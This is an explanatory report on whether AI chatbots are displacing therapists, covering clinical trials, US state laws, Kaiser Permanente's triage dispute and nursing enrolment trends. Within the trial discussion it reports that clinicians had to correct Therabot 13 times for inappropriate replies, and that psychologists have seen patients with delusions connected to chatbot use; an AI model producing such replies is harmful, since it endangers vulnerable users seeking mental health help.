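The result of a trial depends heavily on what the comparison group receives. Many people with depression improve without treatment, partly because they tend to join trials when they feel worst. Researchers therefore assign some participants at random to a control group. The weakest control is a waiting list, whose members get the chatbot later and nothing in the meantime. A chatbot that beats a waiting list is better than nothing, but may not be as good as a therapist.

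Therabot, built at Dartmouth College, was the first generative AI chatbot for mental health to show clinical results in a published trial, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). The psychiatrist Michael Heinz and the clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson began work on it in 2019. Their trial, published in March 2025, enrolled 210 adults who had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot on their phones for four weeks, and the rest were on a waiting list (Xi, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*).

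Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also fell more among Therabot users, who spent about six hours with the chatbot on average. *The Therabot study*, from Upheal, which sells AI software to therapists, equates this to eight 45-minute sessions.

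The extra 3.5 points are a worthwhile gain for somebody who would otherwise get no care. But the final measurement came only eight weeks after the start, and participants knew which group they were in, which can bias questionnaire answers. The trial also tested Therabot with clinicians on call. Staff read the conversations and contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written.

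*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 US adults who used a chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs some of the researchers. Average symptoms of depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks, a large change. But 57.2% of participants were in a group the researchers classed as non-responding, and the average improvement came largely from the others. The results are hard to interpret because the study had no control group and some of the people who improved would have recovered anyway.

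Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, give more modest estimates. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) covered 39 trials, most of them of older chatbots that choose from prepared replies. A later analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, summarised in Yesil's *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (2026), covered 20 trials of generative AI. Both meta-analyses express the benefit over the control group in standard deviations.

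| | Mostly older chatbots (39 trials) | Generative AI (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit for depression | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) |
| Benefit for anxiety | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. If patients' scores on the 27-point depression questionnaire have a standard deviation of five points, a benefit of 0.21 is about one point. A stricter statistical method widened the interval for generative AI and depression to include zero. The intervals in the two columns overlap too much to show whether generative chatbots work better or worse than the older ones.

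The evidence is poor. Of the 20 generative AI trials, 14 had a high risk of bias and only two had a low risk. Few followed patients for longer than three months. Yesil concludes that health systems should use chatbots to support clinical staff rather than replace them. Trials take a year or more to run and publish, so most of these tested weaker models than those on sale in late 2026.

### Comparisons with human therapists

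A Stockholm University trial published in October 2026 comes closer to what therapists fear, because AI did part of their work for real patients. Per Carlbring, a professor of clinical psychology, and colleagues recruited 263 adults with social anxiety for a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The course was based on a self-help book. Four of the six groups also received weekly written feedback on their homework, from either an AI model or one of 13 therapists. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and a sixth was put on a waiting list.

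Among the people who received feedback, the researchers deliberately misinformed half about who was writing it. Some believed that a therapist was answering when it was AI, and others believed the reverse. This separates the effect of the feedback from that of expectations. The ethics authority approved the design on condition that participants knew in advance that some information might be false.

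| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from AI | about 40 | about 28 |
| Feedback from a therapist | about 40 | about 26 |

The scores are from a 68-point social anxiety questionnaire, where lower is better. Before the trial, about three in four participants expected better results from a human. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) found no measurable difference afterwards in symptoms, side effects or the quality of the relationship, whoever wrote the feedback and whatever participants believed. Some people who received AI feedback wrote back that no one had ever understood them so well.

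The trial was too small to show that the two kinds of feedback are equally good. About 88 people received each. If final scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, the two-point gap would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so AI could be slightly better or more than five points worse. The trial's entry in the public ISRCTN register, *PSY-CHAI*, describes a *non-inferiority* design, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. Carlbring's team plans a larger study to settle this.

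Written feedback is also only a small part of what a therapist does. Much of the improvement may have come from the course itself, which taught the method, and if so, any competent feedback might have worked about as well. A licensed psychologist checked every AI message before sending it, though none needed changing. Carlbring said, "We have not shown that AI can replace psychologists".

But the trial suggests how a clinic might need fewer psychologists. If a psychologist spends ten minutes a week on each patient's homework, 90 patients take 15 hours a week. If checking an AI draft takes two minutes, the same 15 hours cover 450 patients. A service with a long queue could then treat five times as many people in the online course, while one with a fixed budget and no queue could cut those hours by 80%.

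#### Scoring whole sessions

A 2025 study by Acevedo and colleagues compared the quality of complete sessions. A psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5 each held a 45-minute text conversation with a person playing a patient. Seventy-five mental health professionals rated the transcripts without knowing that AI was involved. According to Psychiatric News (2025), 43% rated the psychiatrist as very skilful, compared with 16% for ChatGPT. The model was already old, and the psychiatrist could not see or hear the patient.

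In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, 2026), 65 university students with mild to moderate distress each had one 30-minute CBT session with a chatbot. A second model monitored the time and the conversation, and prompted the chatbot to move on to each new phase of the session. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the 66-point Cognitive Therapy Scale, which supervisors use to judge human therapists. The usual threshold for competence is 40.

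The chatbot reached the passing score of 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in 18 earlier studies (Dolan, 2026, *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*). The gap was no longer statistically significant when Herbener and colleagues compared the chatbot with only the six best studies of human therapists. The threshold is demanding, since the average human therapist in the research barely passed.

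The chatbot did better than human therapists on warmth, empathy and collaboration, but worse on the technical skills of CBT, such as identifying a client's key beliefs and adapting the method to the person. This doesn't fit well with the idea, from the payroll study of young workers, that AI replaces what people learn from books but not what they learn from practice, since empathy is supposed to come from experience and CBT techniques are taught in textbooks. But adapting a technique to a particular client also takes practice, and that was one of the chatbot's weakest points.

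Several features of the study may have raised or lowered the chatbot's scores. The study excluded students with severe distress or a diagnosis, who are harder to treat. Raters knew they were scoring AI, and they applied a scale designed for audio and video to text alone. Herbener also pointed out that skill in a session is different from making people better.

In another experiment, participants compared excerpts from real therapy sessions with excerpts from a customised version of GPT-4. They rated the AI higher for empathy until they learned which was which, according to PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*. In the Stockholm trial, however, being told that AI was writing made no difference to recovery. These results suggest that distaste for AI therapy may affect who signs up for it more than how well it works for those who do.

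### New patients or lost ones

A chatbot takes work from a therapist only if the user would otherwise have seen one, and many users would not have. A March 2026 poll by the health research group KFF, cited by Sentio, found that 28% of US adults aged 18 to 29 had turned to chatbots for mental health support, and that uninsured adults were especially likely to. *AI therapy boom as 41% of Britons turn to ChatGPT for counselling* (Johnston, 2026) reports, based on British Medical Association research, that England's waiting lists for mental health care hold almost 1.7 million people.

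Many US psychologists have had more demand than they could meet. In APA's surveys of practitioners, 60% had no openings for new patients in 2022 and 56% had none in 2023. A waiting list protects a therapist's income. If a therapist has 25 weekly appointments and ten people waiting, and three of the ten settle for a chatbot, every appointment is still full. The therapist would notice no effect until the list was empty. After that, each further person who chose a chatbot would leave an hour unpaid.

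There is some evidence that chatbots also attract people who could have had human help. A survey for the charity Mind asked people in Britain why they had used a chatbot instead of formal support, such as a family doctor or counselling.

| Reason for using a chatbot instead | Share |
|---|---|
| Preferred AI to formal support | 31% |
| Could not get access to formal support | 18% |
| Existing support did not meet their needs | 11% |

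More of them preferred AI than lacked access, which counts against the view that chatbots mainly serve people who cannot get care from the health system. But some of those who preferred AI would probably have gone without help rather than see a therapist, so therapists did not lose them as clients.

Therapists may lose young people to chatbots first. In an Ipsos BVA survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland in early 2026, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 37% for a psychologist (Insurance Journal, 2026). Friends (68%) and parents (61%) were ahead of both. Among British adults, 64% of those aged 25 to 34 had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, compared with 37% of all adults and 15% of those aged 55 and over, according to Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots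 for mental health support*. Because "wellbeing" is a broad term, these figures could include people who had only once asked for tips on sleeping better.

Private counsellors are more at risk than therapists in public services. In a 2026 survey by the UK's National Counselling and Psychotherapy Society (NCPS, 2026), 70.9% of the members surveyed had seen clients who went private because of delays in the National Health Service. These clients pay to avoid a wait, and a chatbot is both cheap and immediate. Therapists in public services are less at risk because their queues would take years to clear even if many people left them.

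Chatbots could also lead people to therapists. A person who first describes a panic attack to ChatGPT may learn that it is treatable and look for a professional. Others will need help because of a chatbot. In APA's April survey, 15% of psychologists reported patients with distorted thinking or delusions connected with chatbot use. Mind received no safeguarding concerns about AI before 2026, but nearly 10% of all safeguarding concerns since January have involved AI.

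No published study has yet tracked whether people who start using a chatbot book fewer therapy appointments than similar people who do not. Until one does, employment is the best available sign, and it does not suggest large losses so far. The US government expects counsellor jobs to grow by 18% by 2035, according to The Professions Cloud's *Will AI Replace Therapists?* (2026).

### State laws against AI therapy

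Some US states require by law that a human provide therapy. Illinois passed the best-known of these laws, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in August 2025. Nevada had passed a similar law two months earlier, and Utah had chosen to regulate mental health chatbots instead of banning them.

| State | Passed | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | March 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI; limits on advertising and on selling users' data |
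| Nevada | June 2025 | Companies may not claim that their AI can provide mental health care; therapists may use AI only for administrative work |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy; AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions by itself; fines of up to $10,000 per violation |

The Professions Cloud describes a "wave" of such state laws by October 2026.

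Therapists in Illinois may still use AI to schedule appointments, send bills and keep notes, though recording a session for this purpose requires the client's written consent. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members include many therapists, campaigned for the law, and the state department that licenses therapists backed it. Both argued that patients need protection from unqualified software. Earlier in 2025, APA had made a similar case to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, warning it about chatbots that pose as therapists.

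The supporters' safety argument has evidence behind it, including the 13 corrections that Therabot needed in a small, supervised trial. But a therapists' association also gains when the law keeps out a cheaper competitor. Either motive could lead to support for a ban, so that support cannot be used to measure how much its backers fear for their jobs. Of the psychiatrists surveyed by the American Psychiatric Association, 77% wanted therapy apps to need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. Unlike a ban, this would let an effective app onto the market.

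The bans protect less work than they seem to, because they apply only to products and services offered as therapy. People can still discuss personal problems with general chatbots such as ChatGPT at any hour. In the European survey, 96% of respondents used a general chatbot. Slingshot AI stopped offering its mental health app in Illinois and complained that the law had banned apps like its own but not general chatbots. If so, the law may have removed the product with more clinical oversight.

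The Illinois law also sets no minimum number of therapists for a clinic. It allows AI to draft recommendations and treatment plans if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. A clinic could therefore probably use the Stockholm arrangement, in which one psychologist checks AI's messages to many patients. The law is clearer about therapy sessions than about the work around them, such as triage, over which Kaiser Permanente therapists went on strike in March 2026.

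## The Kaiser Permanente dispute over mental health triage

Kaiser Permanente is a non-profit organisation that insures 12.9 million people and treats them in its own hospitals and clinics. Its therapists in Northern California say that software and clerical staff have already taken over one part of their work, triage, which is the first assessment of how urgently a patient needs care and what kind. Triage matters more at Kaiser than at an ordinary clinic because members need a referral from Kaiser before their insurance covers therapy.

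The therapists' union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers, often blames AI for the change. But according to the union's detailed account, most of the triage went to telephone staff who read from a script and to an online questionnaire that appears to follow fixed rules.

### Triage before the change

Until late 2023, people in Northern California who contacted Kaiser about their mental health spoke to a licensed therapist by phone. In a complaint to state regulators, the National Union of Healthcare Workers (2025) described calls of 10 to 15 minutes in which the therapist took a brief history, asked about self-harm, made a preliminary diagnosis and chose the next step. A patient in crisis went to the emergency room, a patient at risk got an appointment within 48 hours, and others got one within ten business days.

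Many clinics had therapists who did only triage. New ones spent four weeks watching an experienced colleague and took about a year to become fully competent. They learned to notice a caller's tone and pace of speech, and to ask parents about changes in a child's sleep or appetite. This account comes from the union's side of the dispute. But Kaiser's own job description for a triage psychologist, which the union attached, also lists screening and assessment and requires a licence.

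### The telephone script and the online questionnaire

Since January 2024, calls from new patients have gone to telephone service representatives, clerical staff who need only a high school diploma. They ask one to four scripted questions, and the call typically lasts less than three minutes. If a caller reports thoughts of harming themselves or someone else, the representative transfers the call to Kaiser's Regional Triage Center, where licensed clinicians still do triage. Other callers get an appointment, a class or a referral to an outside therapy company. People who walk into a clinic still see a licensed clinician.

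The online tool, E-Visit, came slightly earlier, in late 2023. Members who think they have anxiety or depression answer up to 15 questions about the previous two weeks. In a second complaint, the National Union of Healthcare Workers (2026) traced eight of the questions to the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question test for depression, and seven to the GAD-7, the equivalent for anxiety. Each answer scores from 0 to 3. E-Visit omits the PHQ-9 question about thoughts of death or self-harm. Instead, its opening page directs people with thoughts of harming themselves to phone their clinic.

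The complaint gives the results of four runs between April and June 2026, each with answers of a different severity.

| Depression score (maximum 24) | Anxiety score (maximum 21) | What E-Visit recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stress-management support, self-care apps or health classes |
| 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with an outside company, Meru Health |
| 14 | 13 | The same |
| 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with another company, Two Chairs, or therapy at Kaiser |

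In the last run, the user reported every symptom nearly every day. E-Visit offered therapy but did not say how soon, although a patient this ill may need to be seen within 48 hours. The union also objects that a one-point difference in score can move a patient from "mild" to "moderate". That boundary seems not to have mattered in these runs, because mild and moderate scores led to the same offer. Four runs are too few to work out the exact rule.

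The recommendations appeared within seconds. Kaiser wrote in a December 2025 blog post that a health professional reviews e-visit answers and that the member receives a reply within four hours. The post covers e-visits in general, which Kaiser offers for about 30 health concerns, so it may not describe the mental health version. Ibarra (2026), in *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients*, reported that union members had seen no evidence of clinicians reviewing the answers in real time, or at all. A clinician might still check the answers after the patient has received a recommendation.

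### Which parts are AI

The National Union of Healthcare Workers wrote in its notice of the March 2026 strike that "telephone operators and artificial intelligence decide the next step". In its July complaint, the union described E-Visit as an automated algorithm and gave no evidence that the tool learns from data or uses a language model. A program that adds up 15 scores and looks up the total in a table would produce the same results.

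| Work | Who or what does it now | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Most first phone calls | Clerical staff with a script | Less qualified, presumably cheaper, staff |
| Online requests about anxiety or depression | E-Visit | Automation, probably by fixed rules |
| Calls that reveal a risk of harm | Licensed clinicians at the Regional Triage Center | Still clinicians, but in a central team |
| Notes of therapy sessions | Abridge, which records the session and drafts the notes | AI that helps the therapist |
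| Therapy | Therapists at Kaiser or outside companies | No use of AI by Kaiser |

Kaiser has not explained how E-Visit works. Its spokesperson told CalMatters, a news organisation that covers California politics, that the tool does not use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions or determine whether care is medically necessary. Even if true, this may not answer the complaint, because the state law that the union cites covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so a simple scoring rule could also break it.

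The distinction matters more for predicting jobs. A health plan could have automated triage with a scored questionnaire long before ChatGPT, and a script for clerical staff needs no software. Kaiser's therapists may therefore have lost this work to cost-cutting that had little to do with better AI. But an employer that already accepts a 15-question form in place of a clinician's call might readily accept a voice agent that can hold a conversation.

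### Lost posts and missed patients

The most specific evidence of lost posts comes from Kaiser's medical centre in Walnut Creek. Romeo (2026) reports in *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* that Harimandir Khalsa, a triage clinician there, started on a team of nine a little over three years ago and is now one of three. Khalsa takes almost two dozen triage calls a day, typically up to a third of them with patients who have struggled to get appropriate care.

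The timing fits, since the team was at full size shortly before Kaiser changed the system. But this is one clinician's account of one clinic, and it does not show what happened to the other six. They may have resigned, or they may still work for Kaiser at the Regional Triage Center or as therapists. The account also does not separate the effect of E-Visit from that of the telephone staff. To settle this, Kaiser would need to publish the number of triage clinicians at each clinic before and after the change.

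Kaiser could lose most of its triage posts with little change in its total number of therapists. The union says thousands of patients go through the new system each week. If the number were 5,000, and each clinician could take 24 calls a day, five days a week, about 42 clinicians could do all the triage. That is less than 2% of the roughly 2,400 mental health staff the union represents in the region, though the true share was probably higher because triage teams also had other duties. Kaiser told employees in March 2026 that it had hired more mental health workers. It also reported 321 students in its training programme for future clinicians in a progress report to the California Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates health plans. Kaiser could have added these workers and students while cutting triage posts.

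The union also collected more than 70 reports of patients harmed by faulty triage in the first half of 2025. In one, a patient phoned Kaiser after a recent suicide attempt. The script asked only about thoughts of self-harm in the past five days, and the patient answered no. The representative booked an appointment more than a week away. When the patient arrived, the therapist found active suicidal thoughts and arranged an emergency hospital admission.

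A trained clinician would probably have asked a follow-up question, so the case is good evidence of a flaw in the script, but it cannot show how often the system fails. Therapists report only the mistakes they see and choose to write down, and nobody has published an error rate for the licensed clinicians who previously did triage.

### The strike of March 18, 2026

The previous contract ended a ten-week strike in 2022 and expired in September 2025. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Kaiser mental health workers approve contract after 10-week strike*, it gave therapists about two extra hours a week for work such as answering patients' messages. Negotiations for a new contract started in the summer of 2025 and were still going on when about 2,400 therapists, psychologists and social workers struck for a day on March 18, 2026. Their formal ground for striking was that Kaiser had changed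 triage without bargaining over it.

More than 23,000 Kaiser nurses joined the therapists, Newsday reported. Their union, the California Nurses Association, said it shared the therapists' concerns and wanted humans to care for patients. The issue therefore had support well beyond mental health, but the nurses' participation is not evidence that AI had replaced any of them.

Kaiser denied the union's claim that it was replacing therapists with AI, and said AI would not replace human assessment or make care decisions. Newsday reported that Kaiser did not use AI for therapy, but that the union feared the technology would become good enough to tempt the company to do so. The strike was therefore partly about triage work therapists had already lost and partly about therapy work they might lose later.

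The argument over future job losses centred on a sentence in Kaiser's 2025 contract with its Southern California therapists, which states that the intention of new technology "is not to replace but to assist" them. Kaiser refused to include the sentence in its Northern California contract. The union says that when its negotiators asked whether this foreshadowed layoffs, Kaiser officials answered that they wanted "flexibility".

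The sentence would protect fewer jobs than the attention it got suggests, because it states an intention and sets no minimum number of therapists. Two other proposals could put more jobs at risk. The union says Kaiser wants more freedom to lay off therapists and to send patients to outside companies, and has drafted severance terms. Those patients may still see a human therapist, so Kaiser could cut its own staff without AI taking over therapy.

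The union says Kaiser also wants to cut the time therapists have for notes and messages. Cutting two hours a week for each of 2,400 therapists would free 4,800 hours, the working time of 120 people on 40-hour weeks. Abridge, the note-writing software, makes such a cut easier to justify. Kaiser began introducing it in 2024, according to *SF Supervisors Hold Hearing on Kaiser's Push to Expand AI Use* (Maxwell, 2026). Kaiser says the software reduces paperwork and that patients must consent to the recording. Some therapists say managers press them to use it to keep up with growing caseloads.

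### Regulators and city supervisors

The union filed its complaint about E-Visit on July 20, 2026, with the California regulator and the US Department of Labor. The regulator told CalMatters that no union had previously complained about a health plan's use of algorithms and AI in mental health care. But the union's April 2025 complaint about triage in Southern California had already mentioned a computer algorithm, according to Courthouse News' *Kaiser accused of illegally using clerical staff, algorithms to triage suicidal patients* (2025).

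California law allows only doctors, registered nurses and other qualified health professionals to perform triage. Unlicensed staff may ask a patient questions on a professional's behalf, but they may not use the answers to assess the patient or to decide when the patient needs to see a professional. Kaiser says its clerical staff make appointments and pass emergencies to clinicians. The union says they do more than that. It argues that because Kaiser reserves some outside referrals for patients with mild to moderate symptoms, a representative who makes such a referral has in effect judged how severe the symptoms are. The regulator said in July that it was investigating and that the details were confidential.

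Kaiser's record gives the regulator reason to look closely. In 2023 Kaiser agreed to pay a $50 million fine and invest $150 million after the state found serious delays in mental health care, and in February 2026 it reached a $31 million settlement with the US Department of Labor. Kaiser has largely blamed such problems on a shortage of clinicians. A shortage could also explain the new triage system, since therapists taken off the phones can treat patients instead. But that would help patients only if Kaiser kept those therapists and if the clerical staff and software directed people to the right care.

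The day after the complaint, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, held a hearing on Kaiser's contract proposals. The city and other public employers paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums last year for more than 39,000 employees and retirees, according to KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health* (2026). Kaiser's executives did not attend. One supervisor, Rafael Mandelman, took their absence to suggest that the workers' account was "pretty accurate", but a company in contract talks and under state investigation may have other reasons to stay away. In a statement, Kaiser described E-Visit as one of several ways to get care and pointed out that every screen shows a number to reach a live person. According to the union, clerical staff usually answer calls to a clinic.

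San Francisco's supervisors have no power over the contract, but they represent a large customer. By early September they had adopted a resolution urging Kaiser to limit its use of AI in mental health care (Gokhale, 2026, *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*). Kaiser and the union had planned to start mediation in August, after more than a year of talks without an agreement.

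### Monitoring of advice-line nurses

Kaiser's nurses also triage patients by phone for both physical and mental health problems. In July 2026, its advice-line nurses complained that AI and workplace surveillance were making their jobs and patient care worse (Johnson, 2026, *Kaiser nurses say AI, workplace surveillance are making their jobs*). CalMatters describes their concern as Kaiser's use of AI and other software to monitor their calls.

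The therapists say Kaiser took triage away from them, while these nurses still do triage but object to how Kaiser monitors them. Monitoring can still affect jobs if it shortens calls, because fewer nurses can then handle the same number of patients. The nurses' complaint is not evidence that Kaiser has cut jobs this way.

### The agreement with 62,000 other workers

Kaiser had meanwhile reached an agreement on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its nurses, technicians and other staff. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, describe how 17 union and 17 management representatives negotiated it in six meetings between May and August 2025. The three researchers, two of them from MIT, watched the talks. Kochan had earlier presented both sides with a plan for involving workers in AI decisions, and Kaiser and the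 Alliance could comment on a draft of the report. The account is therefore not fully detached, which makes its criticisms of the agreement more persuasive.

| Subject | What the agreement provides | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Refers to an older agreement that protects workers against layoffs when technology changes | Adds no new protection |
| Retraining | A joint task force identifies training needs | The task force only advises the departments that write training plans |
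| A say in AI | Five union and five management members discuss large AI projects; over 3,500 local teams of staff and managers suggest uses | The task force can recommend but not veto |
| Monitoring | Kaiser must tell the union about new AI that monitors productivity or performance | Notice only, and local contracts govern disputes |

Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions agreed in *AI and Technology* (2025) that AI shall "complement clinical judgment and professional practice". The unions had wanted a say from the "inception" of each project, meaning before Kaiser chose a tool. Managers objected that ideas start in many places at once and that the word would invite formal complaints. The final text promises workers input that "may include" the stage of identifying problems. The unions also repeatedly requested a full list of the AI tools already in use, but managers said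 this might not be feasible. Kochan and colleagues conclude that the statement of shared values sets no clear, enforceable limits.

Like the therapists, Alliance members went on strike. They walked out for five days in October 2025, and one member union, representing nurses and other clinicians in Southern California and Hawaii, struck for four weeks in early 2026. Those strikes came during long disputes over pay and other economic terms, after the two sides had settled the wording on AI. Kaiser eventually agreed to raises of 21.5% over four years, and the AI agreement became an addendum to each local contract. Kaiser Permanente (2026) announced in April that Alliance members had ratified 52 of these contracts after nearly 11 months of bargaining. The task force was due within 120 days of ratification, or by about mid-August 2026.

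Existing job protection probably best explains why the Alliance reached an agreement on AI and the therapists did not. The Alliance's unions belong to a formal partnership with Kaiser that dates from 1997 and has long included the agreement on layoffs. Kochan and colleagues noticed that the negotiators hardly discussed job security, and attribute this partly to the earlier agreement. Kaiser was proposing to make layoffs easier while the therapists were bargaining, so a promise to consult them about AI would have been worth much less.

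The two groups also negotiated over different things. The Alliance agreed on procedures for technology that Kaiser would mostly introduce later, whereas the therapists wanted to reverse a change Kaiser had made two years earlier and, they say, refused to bargain over. A task force places few limits on management, while a promise not to replace therapists could restrict its staffing decisions for years. Kaiser did accept the "not to replace but to assist" sentence in Southern California, but only after therapists there had been on strike for about six months.

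## Applications and enrolment in nursing, counselling and computing

People who are choosing a career, or thinking of leaving one, can respond to AI by training for different work. If fear of AI is sending them into care work, applications to nursing and counselling courses should have grown since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, especially among older people leaving office jobs. The records are good enough to check this for nursing in the US and England, but they are much poorer for therapists and rarely include applicants' reasons.

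### Applicants through NursingCAS

NursingCAS, a US service run by the American Association of Colleges of Nursing (AACN), lets students apply to several nursing schools with one form. AACN's *NursingCAS Application Cycle Closes with Most Applicants to Date* (2026) reports that 75,078 people applied in the 2024–25 cycle, 16% more than in the previous one. They sent 112,267 applications, an increase of 24%. The cycle closed on January 29, 2026, so it includes people who decided to apply during 2025.

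Both increases overstate the growth in interest. Applications grew faster than applicants because each person applied to more schools. The number of applicants grew partly because 29 new schools joined NursingCAS, so students who would once have applied to those schools directly are now counted in its total.

| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | about 64,700 | 75,078 | +16% |
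| Applications | about 90,500 | 112,267 | +24% |
| Applications per applicant | 1.40 | 1.50 | +7% |
| Schools receiving applications | 253 | 282 | +11% |
| Applicants per school | 256 | 266 | +4% |

The 2023–24 applicant and application numbers are calculated from AACN's growth rates. The figure of 253 schools is based on the assumption that all 29 new schools received applications and that no school left. In that case, applicants per school rose by only about 4%.

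The 4% also depends on how popular the new schools were. If each drew half as many applicants as an existing member, perhaps because it joined late in the cycle, applicants per existing school rose by nearly 10%. If each drew 50% more applicants than an existing member, applicants per existing school fell by about 1%.

AACN's yearly survey of nursing schools gives a second estimate that does not depend on which schools belong to NursingCAS. *Schools of Nursing See Enrollment Increases Across Most Program Levels* (2026) covers 998 schools, about 90% of those AACN approached in fall 2025. Applications to entry-level bachelor's programmes, the usual route into registered nursing at a university, rose by 17.1%. If applications per person rose by 7% at these schools too, the number of people applying rose by about 9%. The number of applicants therefore probably grew by between 4% and 10%.

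### US nursing enrolment and limited places

Entry-level bachelor's programmes had 283,303 students in fall 2025, an increase of 19,830 or 7.6%. That was the fastest growth in ten years.

| Year | Change in entry-level enrolment |
|---|---|
| 2016 | +3.6% |
| 2017 | +4.3% |
| 2018 | +5.7% |
| 2019 | +5.1% |
| 2020 | +5.6% |
| 2021 | +3.3% |
| 2022 | −1.4% |
| 2023 | +0.3% |
| 2024 | +4.9% |
| 2025 | +7.6% |

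Nursing enrolment was growing by about 4.6% a year before ChatGPT. It shrank in 2022 and hardly grew in 2023, so part of the recent rise is recovery. Between 2021 and 2025 it grew by about 12% in total, compared with about 20% if the earlier pace had continued. Fear of AI may have contributed to the 2025 figure, but enrolment is still below its earlier trend, which it fell behind before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

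Enrolment also rose in master's programmes (6.8%) and in practice doctorates (5.9%), which train nurse practitioners among others. Most of those students are already nurses, so these increases are weak evidence about how many people are entering the profession.

Nursing schools rejected 93,176 qualified applications in 2025, of which 75,255 were for entry-level bachelor's programmes. AACN stresses that these are applications, not applicants. If 100 qualified people each apply to two schools that have 90 places between them, the schools will reject 110 applications but leave only ten people without a place. Schools therefore turned away fewer than 93,176 would-be nurses, and AACN does not estimate how many.

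Nursing schools cannot easily add places. Students have to practise on wards under experienced nurses, called preceptors, and AACN names shortages of preceptors, clinical placements, teachers and classrooms, along with budget cuts, as the main obstacles. A school with placements for 100 students will admit 100 whether 120 or 400 qualified people apply, so more applications lead to more rejections and higher entry grades without increasing the number of nurses.

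The shortage of nursing teachers is hard to fix, because most full-time teaching posts require a master's or doctoral degree and schools rejected nearly 17,000 qualified applications to graduate programmes in 2025. Enrolment in research doctorates fell from 5,145 in 2013 to 4,077. Entry-level enrolment still grew by nearly 20,000 students in a single year, so the limit on places slows growth but does not stop it.

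### Nursing applicants in England

UCAS, the UK's shared admissions service, counts applicants as well as applications, and nearly every nursing degree uses it, so its figures are easier to interpret than those from NursingCAS. The figures below come from the Council of Deans of Health's *UCAS deadline applicant statistics for June 2025* (2025); the nursing union's *Number of domestic applicants to nursing courses falls to new low* (Royal College of Nursing, 2025) and a second release from the union (Royal College of Nursing, 2025); and Jordan and Grant's UCAS slides, *30 June Deadline 2026* (2026).

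| Year | Applicants by June 30 | Of whom UK residents | UK residents accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 31,780 | 30,370 | 13,250 |
| 2020 | 37,990 | 36,130 | 15,250 |
| 2021 | 45,740 | 42,950 | 17,140 |
| 2022 | 43,170 | 39,340 | 15,660 |
| 2023 | 36,400 | 32,830 | 13,520 |
| 2024 | 33,560 | 30,490 | 13,360 |
| 2025 | 33,450 | 30,040 | 13,400 (by August 14) |
| 2026 | 34,780 | | |

The number of applicants to English nursing courses peaked in 2021, during the pandemic, fell by more than a quarter over the next four years, and rose by 4.0% in 2026. For the UK as a whole, UCAS's *Record number of UK school leavers head into the results period* (2026) reports a 3.5% rise, from 41,890 to 43,370, the largest since 2021.

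Applicants to all UK undergraduate courses rose by 4.6% in 2026, mainly because the country had more 18-year-olds and universities attracted more students from abroad. Nursing's share of applicants slipped from 6.3% to 6.2%, and England had about 24% fewer nursing applicants than in 2021. If AI had made nursing look much safer, nursing's share should have risen.

#### Older applicants

The pandemic offers an example of a wave of career changers. Acceptances to nursing and midwifery courses in England rose by 26% in 2020, and by 43% among students aged 35 and over. Many people had lost work or had time to reconsider it, hospitals were constantly in the news, and the government had just introduced a yearly grant for nursing students.

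The number of UK applicants aged 21 or over to English nursing courses, counted at an earlier deadline, fell from 18,980 in 2021 to 11,190 in 2024 (Personnel Today, 2024). In 2025 universities accepted more nursing students in every age group under 24 and fewer in every older group, according to the Council of Deans of Health's *UCAS end of cycle report briefing* (2025). Acceptances fell most, by 12.8%, among people aged 30 to 34.

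The Council of Deans of Health's *UCAS applicant statistics for January 2026* (2026) shows the same pattern for UK nursing courses.

| Age | Change in nursing applicants, January 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|
| 18 | +7.1% |
| 19 | +1.2% |
| 20 | +5.4% |
| 21–24 | +2.6% |
| 25–29 | −5.3% |
| 30–34 | −9.1% |
| 35 and over | −15.8% |

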